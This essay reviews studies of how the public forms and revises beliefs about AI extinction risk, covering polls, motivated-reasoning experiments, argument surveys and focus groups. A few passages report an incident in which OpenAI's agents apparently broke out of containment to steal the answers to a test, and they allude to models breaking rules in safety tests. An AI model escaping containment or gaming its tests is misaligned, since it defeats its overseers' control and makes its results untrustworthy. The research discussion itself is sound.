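People who agree that AI is risky may still disagree about what it will do. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which later appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. They asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who gave similar patterns of answers, instead of sorting them by age or income in advance.

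*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes four groups. One expected AI to make workers more productive and products cheaper and better. Another, which made up a significant portion of the public, expected companies to replace workers and consumers to suffer. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses, such as restrictions on automation, while the optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as paying for retraining.

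These beliefs already lined up with party, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the divisions. This finding is compatible with the near-equal levels of concern that Eom and colleagues measured, because two people can both call AI very risky for society when one fears for factory jobs and the other fears that China will win. They would disagree as soon as a politician proposed a law.

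The study is only indirect evidence about the extinction debate, because it was about the economy. It does suggest how extinction could become a party issue without either party taking a position on it. If voters come to see AI as enriching one side's friends at the expense of the other's, a speaker who warns of extinction may sound like an ally to some of the audience and an opponent to the rest. Listeners could then reject the speaker without having any view on how AI systems acquire goals.

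*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents, and finds systematic differences in how they expect AI to affect firms, consumers and workers. This is a problem for the view that leaders shape what people believe, because voters who simply copied their representatives should hold more similar beliefs to them. But most voters don't take their party's position from local politicians, and many may not know what their councillor thinks of AI.

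### What polls cannot show about cause

The rise in concern among liberals fits the group-loyalty position, but other explanations would produce the same 61%. Liberals may have read more about the escape of OpenAI's agents, or found the same reports more convincing. They may have grown more worried about AI because they distrust Trump, without hearing any Democratic leader mention extinction. Or they may have reasoned from values they already held, as Zaller allows.

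Leaders may also have followed their voters. A Democratic politician who sees that liberals are worried has an incentive to sound worried too, and a later poll would show leaders and voters in agreement regardless of who moved first. To find out who did, a researcher would need to know when each party's leaders took their positions and measure opinion several times before and after.

Concern within a political group can rise because its membership changes. Suppose 42 of 100 liberals are concerned about extinction, and 20 concerned moderates then start calling themselves liberals. Concern among liberals rises to 62 out of 120, or about 52%, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. A shift this large and one-sided is unlikely in three years, and it would explain only about half of the increase that YouGov found, but a smaller shift may have contributed.

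Interviewing the same people repeatedly removes this last problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reinterviewed 1,241 of its original 1,330 respondents between 16 June and 19 July 2026. A researcher can classify these people by the party they named in the first interview and see whose opinions changed. The second round ended before Coxon resigned in September, so it cannot show how each party reacted to the warning. A later round could, but it would still not show whether a Democrat who had become more worried was persuaded by the warning itself or by the people who repeated it.

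## Do people judge evidence about AI by what they already think?

Polls record what each group thinks of AI, but not how people respond to evidence about it. Two research teams have tested that directly, and their results seem to conflict. In Germany, people often misread figures about AI when they did not like what the figures showed. In the United States, people changed their minds after reading experts' comments on AI, even comments that contradicted their earlier views. The German result seems to support the hardening position, while the American result seems to support parallel updating.

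Both teams studied AI as a tool of government, not as a threat to human survival. They compared people who were wary of AI with people who were enthusiastic about it. These groups are not the same as believers and sceptics about extinction risk, since the AI developers whose fears Coxon described are presumably enthusiastic about the technology.

### Tables with a right answer

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, ran two online experiments with German adults. In the first, 1,692 people read about a survey of residents who had applied for parking permits, and saw a small table of how satisfied the residents were. This is one version:

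| Who processed the applications | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist clerks | 348 | 98 |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 |

Participants then chose which of the two had the better rating. As in Kahan's study of numeracy and gun bans, the biggest number was misleading. The clerks satisfied more people than the AI, but the AI did better because it satisfied 202 out of 243, or 83%, while the clerks satisfied 348 out of 446, or 78%. Other participants saw the same numbers with the rows swapped, so that the clerks did better.

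The second experiment had 2,464 participants and covered two more topics. One table compared conventional and self-driving cars by how many test drives included a fault that endangered lives. The safer type had such a fault in 21 of 128 drives (16%) and the other in 75 of 298 (25%). Another table used the same numbers as the parking table to compare psychiatrists with an AI program at predicting which prisoners would commit another serious crime after early release.

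As a control, some participants saw neutral labels, such as "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", in place of the clerks and the AI. With these labels, people's attitudes to AI made no real difference to their accuracy, which suggests that those who were wary of AI were not simply worse at reading tables.

Hemesath and Tepe had measured those attitudes beforehand with a standard list of 20 statements. Twelve are positive, such as that AI can provide new economic opportunities, and eight are negative, such as that organisations use it to spy on people (Arees, Guntín and colleagues, 2025, *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*). The statement closest to extinction is a negative one, that AI might take control of people. Researchers score the two sets separately because many people are both hopeful and worried. Hemesath and Tepe used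 the positive score to judge how welcome a result was when the AI had done better, and the negative score when the humans had done better. A person who scored high on both would therefore count as welcoming either result.

With the parking table, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw neutral labels, and people whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely to. The pattern for self-driving cars was similar.

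These figures apply to the two ends of the scale, where the right answer was as welcome or as unwelcome as possible. Hemesath and Tepe also divided participants into thirds by how welcome the answer was. For the parking table, their estimates imply a gain of about 13 points in the most favourable third and a loss of about 12 in the least favourable, which is still a large bias for a question about parking permits. They found no substantial differences by age, gender, education or political ideology, but warn that their samples were too small to test this reliably.

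### Right and wrong answers by the same shortcut

Only 52% of participants read the parking table correctly, compared with 66% for cars and 61% for reoffending. Random guessing would have got 50%. If everyone who didn't work out the parking answer had guessed at random, only 4% would have worked it out. The true share may be higher, because the large number of satisfied people makes the wrong answer look right, but most participants evidently did not calculate the percentages. The bias therefore mainly shows what people do when they don't know the answer, and most people who hear experts argue about extinction are in the same position.

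People can reach either answer by comparing only one column of the table. Someone who compares only the satisfied residents will choose the clerks, who satisfied 348 residents to the AI's 202. Someone who compares only the dissatisfied residents will choose the AI, which left 41 dissatisfied to the clerks' 98. That answer is correct, but only by luck. Readers can therefore stop at whichever column fits their existing view of AI, without working out the proportions.

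There is some evidence that people judge data by what they already think. *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (McKenna and Dunning, 2024) reports three studies with 2,799 participants, using figures on gun control. People reached the right conclusion more often when it suited their politics, but they were no better at finding a valid statistical reason for it. The bias was unrelated to how good they were with numbers, contrary to what Kahan and colleagues had inferred, and training in statistics did not reduce it.

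Shortcuts might also explain why people did better on the other two tables. The text above the car table described the faults as a danger to life, and the text about prisoners called the failed predictions "problematic". Both descriptions could have drawn people's attention to the column where the shortcut gives the right answer. However, the parking table went to a different group, who may have been less careful.

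Hemesath and Tepe interpret the bias as motivated reasoning, but people may have been following their expectations rather than their wishes, as may also be true of the biased ratings in earlier studies. The experimenters could randomly assign the tables but not people's attitudes to AI, so they cannot separate disliking AI from expecting it to perform badly. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual experiments in this field often have trouble establishing causes.

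A careful reader could have read the table correctly and still preferred the clerks. With samples of this size, a gap like the one between 78% and 83% would appear by chance about one time in ten if the clerks and the AI were equally good, so someone with strong reasons to trust the clerks could reasonably keep trusting them. This could account for some of the bias on cars and reoffending, where the answers were about which option was more *reliable*. It is a poor explanation for the parking table, where the bias was at least as strong, because those answers were about which option people had *rated* better, and the table is enough to settle that.

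Hemesath and Tepe raise the related possibility that people treat a table as a report from a source they may not trust. They suggest testing this by telling some participants that the figures came from an independent scientific body and others that they came from a partisan think tank.

### Feelings about AI and views on regulation

Hemesath and Tepe expected people's views on regulation to bias their reading too. They found no significant effect for the parking table. For cars, people who saw the AI labels did slightly better when the answer suited their views on regulation, but those who saw neutral labels did slightly worse, so the difference is hard to interpret.

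Only the table on reoffending showed a clear effect. People whose views on regulation clashed with the right answer were up to 15 percentage points less likely to choose it than people who saw neutral labels, but those whose views fitted it were not significantly more likely to choose it. General attitudes to AI showed the same pattern on this table.

Hemesath and Tepe suggest that regulation mattered less because feelings about AI are deeper and because AI regulation had not yet become a party issue. They add that beliefs about crime and justice, which they did not measure, might explain why prisoners were a special case.

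But the difference may come partly from how they measured attitudes to AI and views on regulation. They used 20 statements for the first and only one for the second, because their four statements on regulation turned out to be poorly related to each other. A single question can easily miss a real effect. When they tried a different statement, that each person should judge the benefits and drawbacks of AI for themselves, the effect on the reoffending table was much stronger and ran in both directions.

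If the main result is right, the biased camps in an audience may form around feelings about AI rather than political party. Two people who vote the same way could read the same figures on AI differently because one finds the technology exciting and the other finds it sinister.

### Seven comments one way and one the other

Before collecting data on whether evidence about AI changes people's opinions, Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv set out three possibilities in *The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* (2023). People might move in the direction of new information whatever they thought before, not move at all, or move only when the information agreed with their existing view. The last would polarize an audience that heard both sides.

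In February 2023, the researchers surveyed American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked whether workers would support having an algorithm, instead of a human, make public decisions such as who gets parole, who receives food stamps and where police patrol. Three days later, they invited the workers back for a paid task of reading eight expert comments and rating how positive or negative each one was.

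Some workers read comments about AI and others read comments about fashion. Seven of the eight comments leaned one way. The eighth leaned the other way, to test whether workers were paying attention and to give them a chance to focus on the one expert they agreed with. One positive comment said AI might judge more consistently than humans, who get tired and emotional. One negative comment said an algorithm could discriminate by race without being told anyone's race, by using facts correlated with race, such as living in a poor neighbourhood.

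Four to seven days after the task, the workers received an invitation to a third survey, which asked again about algorithms in public decisions. The survey appeared to come from a different employer and to be unrelated to the earlier task, so workers had little reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In all, 1,502 people completed it.

Workers who had read mostly positive comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely than workers who had read nothing about AI to support using an algorithm to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Those who had read mostly negative comments were 8 points less likely. The comments had little effect on views about using algorithms for parole or restraining orders, the kind of decision people already least wanted to hand to an algorithm.

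The content of the comments seems to have mattered, not just their tone, since cheerful comments about fashion did not make readers keener on algorithms. Of the workers who read positive comments about AI, 26% found the one on its accuracy most persuasive, and only 7% chose the one on consistent judgement. Among those who read negative comments, about a quarter found the one on racial discrimination most persuasive.

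Margalit and Raviv also assigned some workers a human manager and others an algorithm that decided their task. Workers under the algorithm were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort, but did not change their views on whether governments should use such systems. Eight short comments changed opinions more than being managed by an algorithm did, and King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public on use* (2026) stresses this contrast between information and direct experience.

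### Results by prior view

As planned, Margalit and Raviv then divided the workers into a wary half and a favourable half, using their answers to the first survey. The positive comments raised support for algorithms in both halves. The negative comments lowered it in the favourable half but had little effect on the wary half.

The wary workers moved after reading the positive comments, which is strong evidence against the idea that people move only towards what they already believe. The negative comments moved mainly the people who disagreed with them. This brought the two halves closer together, so the updating was not quite parallel either. Perhaps the wary workers had already thought of the risks and so learned little. They might also have had little room to become more opposed, but the results were much the same when Margalit and Raviv left out the tenth of workers at each end of the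 scale.

Margalit and Raviv measured each change against the workers who read about fashion. Guesswork in the first survey would have affected those workers just as much, so it cannot explain this convergence.

It is less certain that the two halves moved by similar amounts after the positive comments. Margalit and Raviv found no statistically significant difference between them, but the workers were split among four sets of comments, positive and negative, on AI and on fashion. If the split was even, fewer than 200 people in each half read any one set. A comparison between groups of that size could easily miss a moderate difference.

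### How both results can be true

Hemesath and Tepe asked people what a table showed, but did not check whether anyone's attitude to AI changed afterwards. Margalit and Raviv did measure changes in opinion, though not whether wary workers judged the positive comments unfairly. Someone could misread an unwelcome table and still become a little more favourable to AI after later reading several good arguments for it.

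The kind of evidence may also matter, because a reader can easily take a table to show the opposite of what it does. If about half of people would read the parking table correctly with neutral labels, a 20-point drop in correct answers means that roughly 70% of those who most disliked the right answer believed the table showed the opposite. If they then revised their opinions, they would move further from the evidence while believing they were following it. A reader may doubt a comment that AI is accurate, but is unlikely to mistake it for a criticism of AI. Figures that need calculation might therefore harden views where a plain argument would soften them, though neither team tested this.

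The amount of evidence on each side also matters. For example, a wary worker might think there is a 20% chance that an algorithm would do better than officials. A fair reader would multiply their odds by 1.2 after each positive comment, but this worker multiplies them by only 1.05. After each negative comment, the worker divides the odds by 1.2, as a fair reader would. After seven positive comments and one negative, the worker's estimate rises from 20% to about 23%. After four of each, it falls to about 13%.

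The same biased reader can therefore be persuaded by lopsided evidence but become more entrenched after balanced evidence. Margalit and Raviv gave everyone a lopsided set, so the wary workers' change of mind does not show how they would have responded to a balanced debate. But bias this strong should have been visible in their results, even with groups of this size, because an enthusiast with the opposite bias would have more than tripled their odds after the mostly positive set, while the wary worker's odds rose by only about a sixth. A milder bias could have gone unnoticed.

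The workers also read the comments calmly, as part of a job. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) reports that American partisans accepted both welcome and unwelcome information when nothing had stirred up their feelings. Margalit and Raviv's result may therefore not hold in an angry debate. The calm setting does not explain why the German result was different, because a table about parking permits is also unlikely to anger readers.

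### From parking permits to extinction

No one can check an extinction estimate against a right answer, so people have more room to interpret the evidence as they please than they had with the parking table. Some of the evidence, though, consists of counts, such as how often two AI models broke the rules in safety tests. A headline might report that one model did so 75 times and another 21 times without mentioning how many tests each took. The German results suggest that readers would be less likely to check the number of tests when the headline supported what they already thought. Hemesath and Tepe caution, however, that Germans are unusually averse to risk and trust their government a lot, which may have made the bias stronger than it would be elsewhere.

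Most of what the public hears about extinction resembles the expert comments more than the tables. But Margalit and Raviv asked what governments should do with algorithms, and their comments included practical considerations that many workers may not have thought of. A short comment about racial bias is also easier to absorb than a five-step argument about machines that resist being switched off.

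The timing of Margalit and Raviv's study may matter more. In February 2023 only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, and Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in their views on algorithms in government. Margalit and Raviv think people may have been open to persuasion because they did not hold those views deeply, an explanation that fits the weak-attitudes position as well as parallel updating. King's College London quoted Margalit as calling the opportunity for agreement across the political spectrum "perhaps only a temporary one". By September 2026 liberals had become much more worried than conservatives that AI would end humanity, so a worker who read the same eight comments now might treat some of them as the other side's talking points.

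## What happens when an extinction argument comes with a rebuttal

The workers in Margalit and Raviv's study read about algorithms in government, not human extinction. Hardly anyone has shown people an extinction argument and a reply to it, then asked them to estimate the risk again. Katja Grace and Nathan Young did this in 2024, though it wasn't really their aim, in an informal survey that Grace describes in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

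### Forty people and a list of counterarguments

AI Impacts is a research group that studies the effects and dangers of advanced AI. Grace and Young had written up, for its wiki, a set of arguments that AI threatens humanity. They wondered whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public, so they surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, about 500 of them in the main round.

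Each person first estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one argument, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. Estimates averaged 24%, but the median was 11%, so a minority of very high answers pulled the average up.

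In the first round, counterarguments appeared underneath each argument. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* contains the published versions. One argument is that humans dominate other animals because they are better at thinking and cooperating, and that AI will dominate humans because it will in effect be a species with superior abilities. The three replies are that humans may owe their dominance more to culture than to individual intelligence, that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them, and that powerful countries today may control weaker ones but do not wipe them out.

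Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen by chance in only about one in 80 surveys. The result confused Grace and Young, because people who lowered their estimates often said they had found the argument fairly compelling. They removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, and estimates then rose overall. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points among people who read a real argument.

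The share who raised their estimates was much the same with counterarguments (17.5%) as without (20%), but far more people lowered their estimates with counterarguments (52.5%) than without (15%).

Grace and Young ran the rounds one after another rather than randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments. If the rounds differed in who was recruited or how people entered their answers, that could explain part of the result. Grace calls the survey "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking. But a deliberate slant seems unlikely, since a group that studies the danger and wrote the arguments itself had no obvious reason to want readers less worried.

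People also read the counterarguments after the argument and saw no reply to them, whereas in a debate the speaker warning of extinction would get to respond. A commenter on Grace's post suggested adding a response to each counterargument, which would help show whether people were weighing the content of the rebuttals or merely reacting to their existence.

### Music, sliders and expert opinion

One of the eleven texts in the survey was a control. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Two of the ten extinction arguments did worse than the control at raising estimates, and readers rated the control the third most compelling of the eleven texts.

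The ratings make some sense, because a reader could find it quite convincing that AI will change music. But ratings in this survey were only loosely related to changes of mind. One person gave an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. This is a reason for caution about other studies, because the best-supported evidence for the hardening position is that people rate arguments for their own side more highly. The music result also suggests that part of the 1.3-point rise may have come from answering the same question twice, not from the arguments.

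How often people changed their answers depended heavily on how they entered them. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. That could make it look as if the argument had persuaded some people and put others off, when most had only failed to reproduce their earlier answer. Buttons can hide real changes, since someone whose estimate rose from 6% to 24% would still press the same one. Even so, people changed their answers about as often with buttons as when they typed a number, which surprised Grace.

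People also gave substantially lower estimates with buttons than with a slider before they had read anything. Young suspects that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. A researcher who used a slider before a debate and buttons after it might therefore wrongly credit the rebuttal for lower estimates.

The appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, was the worst of all the arguments at raising estimates. The version in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* says that typical AI researchers and forecasters often put substantial credence on extinction or similar disempowerment, "e.g. 5%". As readers of Grace's post noticed, the likely problem is that more than half of the participants had given a figure above 5%, so the experts' figure was reassuring to them.

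If that explanation is right, people did learn from the appeal to experts, but their estimates did not move in the intended direction. A figure of 5% should raise the estimate of someone who starts at 1% and lower that of someone who starts at 45%, which would bring sceptics and believers closer together. A warning without a number, like Coxon's, does not have this effect.

### What the fall could conceal

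When estimates fall after people read an argument and a rebuttal, the simplest explanation is that the rebuttal persuaded more people than the argument did. The fall is not evidence of a backfire effect, because everyone read both sides and those who lowered their estimates moved in the direction the rebuttal supported. It is not evidence of polarization either, although the numbers don't rule that out.

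Suppose 20 of the 40 people began as sceptics and 20 as believers. Each row of this table adds up to Grace's reported totals of 21 people moving down, 12 staying put and 7 moving up.

| | Sceptics: down / same / up | Believers: down / same / up |
|---|---|---|
| Both camps move alike | 10 / 6 / 4 | 11 / 6 / 3 |
| The camps converge | 1 / 12 / 7 | 20 / 0 / 0 |
| The camps diverge | 20 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 12 / 7 |

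In the last row, every sceptic became more sceptical and a third of the believers became more worried, as the hardening position predicts. In the middle row, the rebuttals lowered every believer's estimate. Grace's post doesn't break down its results by people's first estimates, so readers can't tell from it which row is closest to the truth.

The parallel-updating position gives the simplest explanation of the survey results, because it requires only that the rebuttals were stronger than the arguments they answered. The weak-attitudes position can also explain the results, since people who had never considered the question might lower their estimate as soon as they learned that a counterargument existed.

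### Two messages about AI at once

More rigorous experiments have randomly assigned people to see one message about AI, an opposing message or both, but they measured support for the technology instead of extinction estimates. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021). Everyone read a short definition of AI, and one group read nothing else. A second group also read that some people say AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" message). A third also read that some people say AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" message). The fourth read both messages in random order.

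Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

| Message | Average support | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 0.93 |
| Social progress | 2.59 | 0.91 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 | 0.93 |
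| Both | 2.55 | 0.86 |

People who read only the hopeful message were 0.18 points more supportive than people who read only the warning, which was the only statistically significant difference between any two groups. Support among people who read both messages fell between those two groups and did not differ significantly from either, or from support among people who read neither. Bingaman and colleagues had expected the two messages to cancel out, but they say they did not find evidence of this, since each message had so little effect on its own.

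The order of the two messages made no significant difference. This counts slightly against the weak-attitudes position, which predicts that people without firm opinions will follow whatever they read last. But each message was only one sentence, so people still had the first in mind when they answered. With fewer than 250 people for each order, the experiment could also have missed a difference of a tenth of a point, as large as the effect of either message.

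The researchers also showed some people pictures, which had no clear effect on their own but strengthened a message that matched them. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful message beside images of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants. It was lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the warning beside images of the murderous machines in the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. That gap is more than twice the gap between the messages overall, so the pictures a news site puts beside a warning may matter as much as the wording.

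The hopeful message also did not rebut the extinction message, since AI could solve many of the world's problems for twenty years and then destroy humanity. A reader who fully accepted both might favour more research and still give a high estimate of extinction risk.

*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem. The study tested real tweets about AI-generated pictures on 1,035 Americans in December 2022. Compared with seeing no tweet, seeing one that called such pictures real art raised support for AI art by 0.23 points on a five-point scale, and seeing one from a worried artist lowered it by 0.28. A *New York Times* tweet covered both sides of a dispute over an AI picture that had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, mentioning the artists who accused the winner of cheating and quoting his reply that he had broken no rules. Support was 0.08 points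 lower among people who saw this tweet than among those who saw none, a difference well within the range of chance.

Brewer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that competing messages can cancel out. But they measured an average effect, and the average can stay the same while two groups' views move further apart. The two-sided group also had only about 200 people, so the true effect could have been anything from a fall of a quarter of a point to a rise of a tenth of a point.

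The Charles Koch Foundation, a philanthropy known for supporting free-market ideas, funded Bingaman and colleagues and partly funded Brewer and colleagues. It might prefer a finding that alarm about AI has little effect on support for the technology. Both teams say they alone were responsible for the design and conclusions, and neither result especially suits a sponsor that dislikes regulation. For example, the worried artist's tweet moved people slightly further than the enthusiast's did.

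### Warnings with no reply

Studies of extinction warnings on their own are much larger, and they show what a rebuttal would have to overcome. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms such as biased decisions, and the third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in subject but not in style.

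The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. When the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. Warnings seem to move people slightly towards the extinction argument. However, capability ratings don't quite measure how likely people think extinction is, because someone can believe that AI could destroy humanity and still think it very unlikely that it will.

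The research mainly aimed to test the Distraction Argument, which, applied to the public, predicts that extinction headlines make people worry less about present harms. In the second experiment, the headlines appeared to lower ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, a borderline result. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. People in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. There is therefore little support for the rebuttal that extinction arguments distract the public, though they might still distract politicians and journalists.

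Campaigners have reported bigger effects. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after spending about three minutes on educational material. But participants were reporting their own change, the same method that made the Stanford students of 1979 look more polarized than they probably were. *AI X-risk in the News* compared people's concern before and after they saw news items about extinction. For an item from *The Economist*, concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Neither test included a rebuttal, and both came from people looking for effective ways to raise awareness. Both also measured concern rather than how likely people think extinction is.

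Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about extinction warnings. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs and children ranked highest overall, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was also last or second-last in most groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

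This method ranks the six messages against each other, so one must come last even if all six are persuasive. It shows that people find a warning about jobs more compelling than one about extinction, but it does not show that the extinction warning left anyone's estimate unchanged. The researchers are from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State. They want public pressure for rules on AI and argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to get it, so the result supports their own advice.

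To explain the poor result, Trippenbach and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people who are thinking about their own death defend their existing worldview more fiercely. If this applies to AI, an extinction argument might make listeners more resistant to whatever follows, including a good rebuttal. However, the test did not measure anyone's views before and after, so it cannot show whether the warnings had this effect. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments moved people towards the warning on average, which would be surprising if most readers were defending themselves against it.

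For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic and reduced their support for regulation. An upbeat speaker could therefore weaken support for strict rules without mentioning extinction.

### A warning from executives and a warning from events

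Engagious compared how liberals and conservatives react to warnings in two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions as they listened. In the first round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and conservatives were not convinced. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* explains that the agents had broken out to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

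Engagious reports that the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that its overall case for safety rules worked with men and women of both ideologies. This result and the poor result for expert opinion in the AI Impacts survey suggest that people may respond better to an event than to the opinion of someone they have reason to doubt. A conservative who distrusts Altman can dismiss his warning more easily than they can dismiss a break-in.

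The comparison is loose, though. Engagious changed several things at once, including adding an argument that AI is dehumanizing and an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Its summary gives no numbers for how far either group moved and mentions no rebuttal like LeCun's, which attributes the incident to badly designed containment. A listener horrified by the story alone might have been much less horrified after hearing that rebuttal.

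Engagious did test an opposing script, which promised enormous gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of its claims, and they doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or tutor children well. But the script promoted AI's benefits without answering the extinction argument, and Engagious itself calls the script's arguments weak. The summary does not name a client, but its main conclusion is that a "compelling narrative" exists for safety rules. The tests therefore look like an attempt to find a winning message, which would have given Engagious little reason to write a strong case for the other side.

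In the first round, participants supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. A rebuttal that lowered their extinction estimates might therefore have barely changed what they wanted the government to do.

### Which studies compared the two camps

None of these studies combined two-sided exposure with a record of people's earlier views and separate results for each camp.

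| Study | Both sides shown? | Earlier views of AI recorded? | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | In some rounds | Yes | None reported |
| Bingaman and colleagues | To one group | No | Party, gender, education, age, religious attendance |
| Brewer and colleagues | To one group | No | Ideology, use of technology news, science fiction viewing |
| Hoes and Gilardi | No | None reported | None reported |
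| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | None reported | Age, gender, parenthood, 2024 vote |
| Engagious | Yes, but with a weak opposing script | None reported | Liberals and conservatives, men and women |

Bingaman and colleagues tested whether their messages affected Democrats, independents and Republicans differently, and they do not list party among the significant interactions. Brewer and colleagues found no significant difference by ideology. Both results are weak evidence against the group-loyalty position, because the messages did not mention politicians and the researchers collected the data before AI had become much of a party issue. They are even weaker evidence about hardening, because most disagreement over AI is within the parties. A message could drive enthusiasts and worriers apart within each party without widening the gap between the parties.

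The spread of answers is better evidence. If reading both messages had hardened people's views, answers should have been more spread out among people who read both than among those who read neither. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, the spread was slightly smaller among those who read both (0.86 compared with 0.93), though this could be chance. If reading both had instead moved the more favourable half of the group up by 0.2 points and the less favourable half down by 0.2, the spread would have grown to roughly 1.1, ignoring people too near the ends of the scale to move that far. An experiment of this size would probably have detected that, but it could not have detected a much smaller split. The published figures also call for some caution, because the article reports a higher average and a smaller spread for the whole sample than for any of the four groups in it.

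Brewer and colleagues measured how far each person's answers were from the middle of the scale. People who saw the worried artist's one-sided tweet gave more extreme answers about AI art, but the researchers report no such effect for the two-sided tweet.

The Program for Public Consultation (2024) at the University of Maryland runs surveys with a fuller kind of two-sided exposure. Participants read a briefing on a proposed policy, judge strong arguments for and against it, and then make a recommendation. One survey covered a proposal to require AI programs to pass safety and bias tests. According to Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, very large majorities of both parties found the arguments for testing convincing. Smaller majorities, with more Republicans than Democrats among them, also found four of the five arguments against it convincing. Since each of these arguments convinced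 more than half of the participants, some people must have been convinced by both sides. This is evidence against the idea that everyone accepts one case and looks for flaws in the other. But participants made their recommendation only after reading everything, so the survey cannot show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

Of these studies, only the AI Impacts survey has extinction estimates from before and after a written rebuttal. Grace and Young made their data public, so anyone could still divide the 40 people by their first estimate, but with about 20 in each group, only a very large split would be detectable. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 89 people answered the same kind of question before and after a public event at Harvard, and their first answers did not significantly predict who changed their estimate.

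## Whether live audiences and experts move closer after hearing the other side

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He presented the argument for AI extinction risk in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, which may make them better than earlier kinds of AI at working out what people want. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

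### How the Harvard audience moved

Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked listeners to estimate the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. Listeners answered anonymously by choosing one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with each answer counted as the middle of its range. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 chose the same range.

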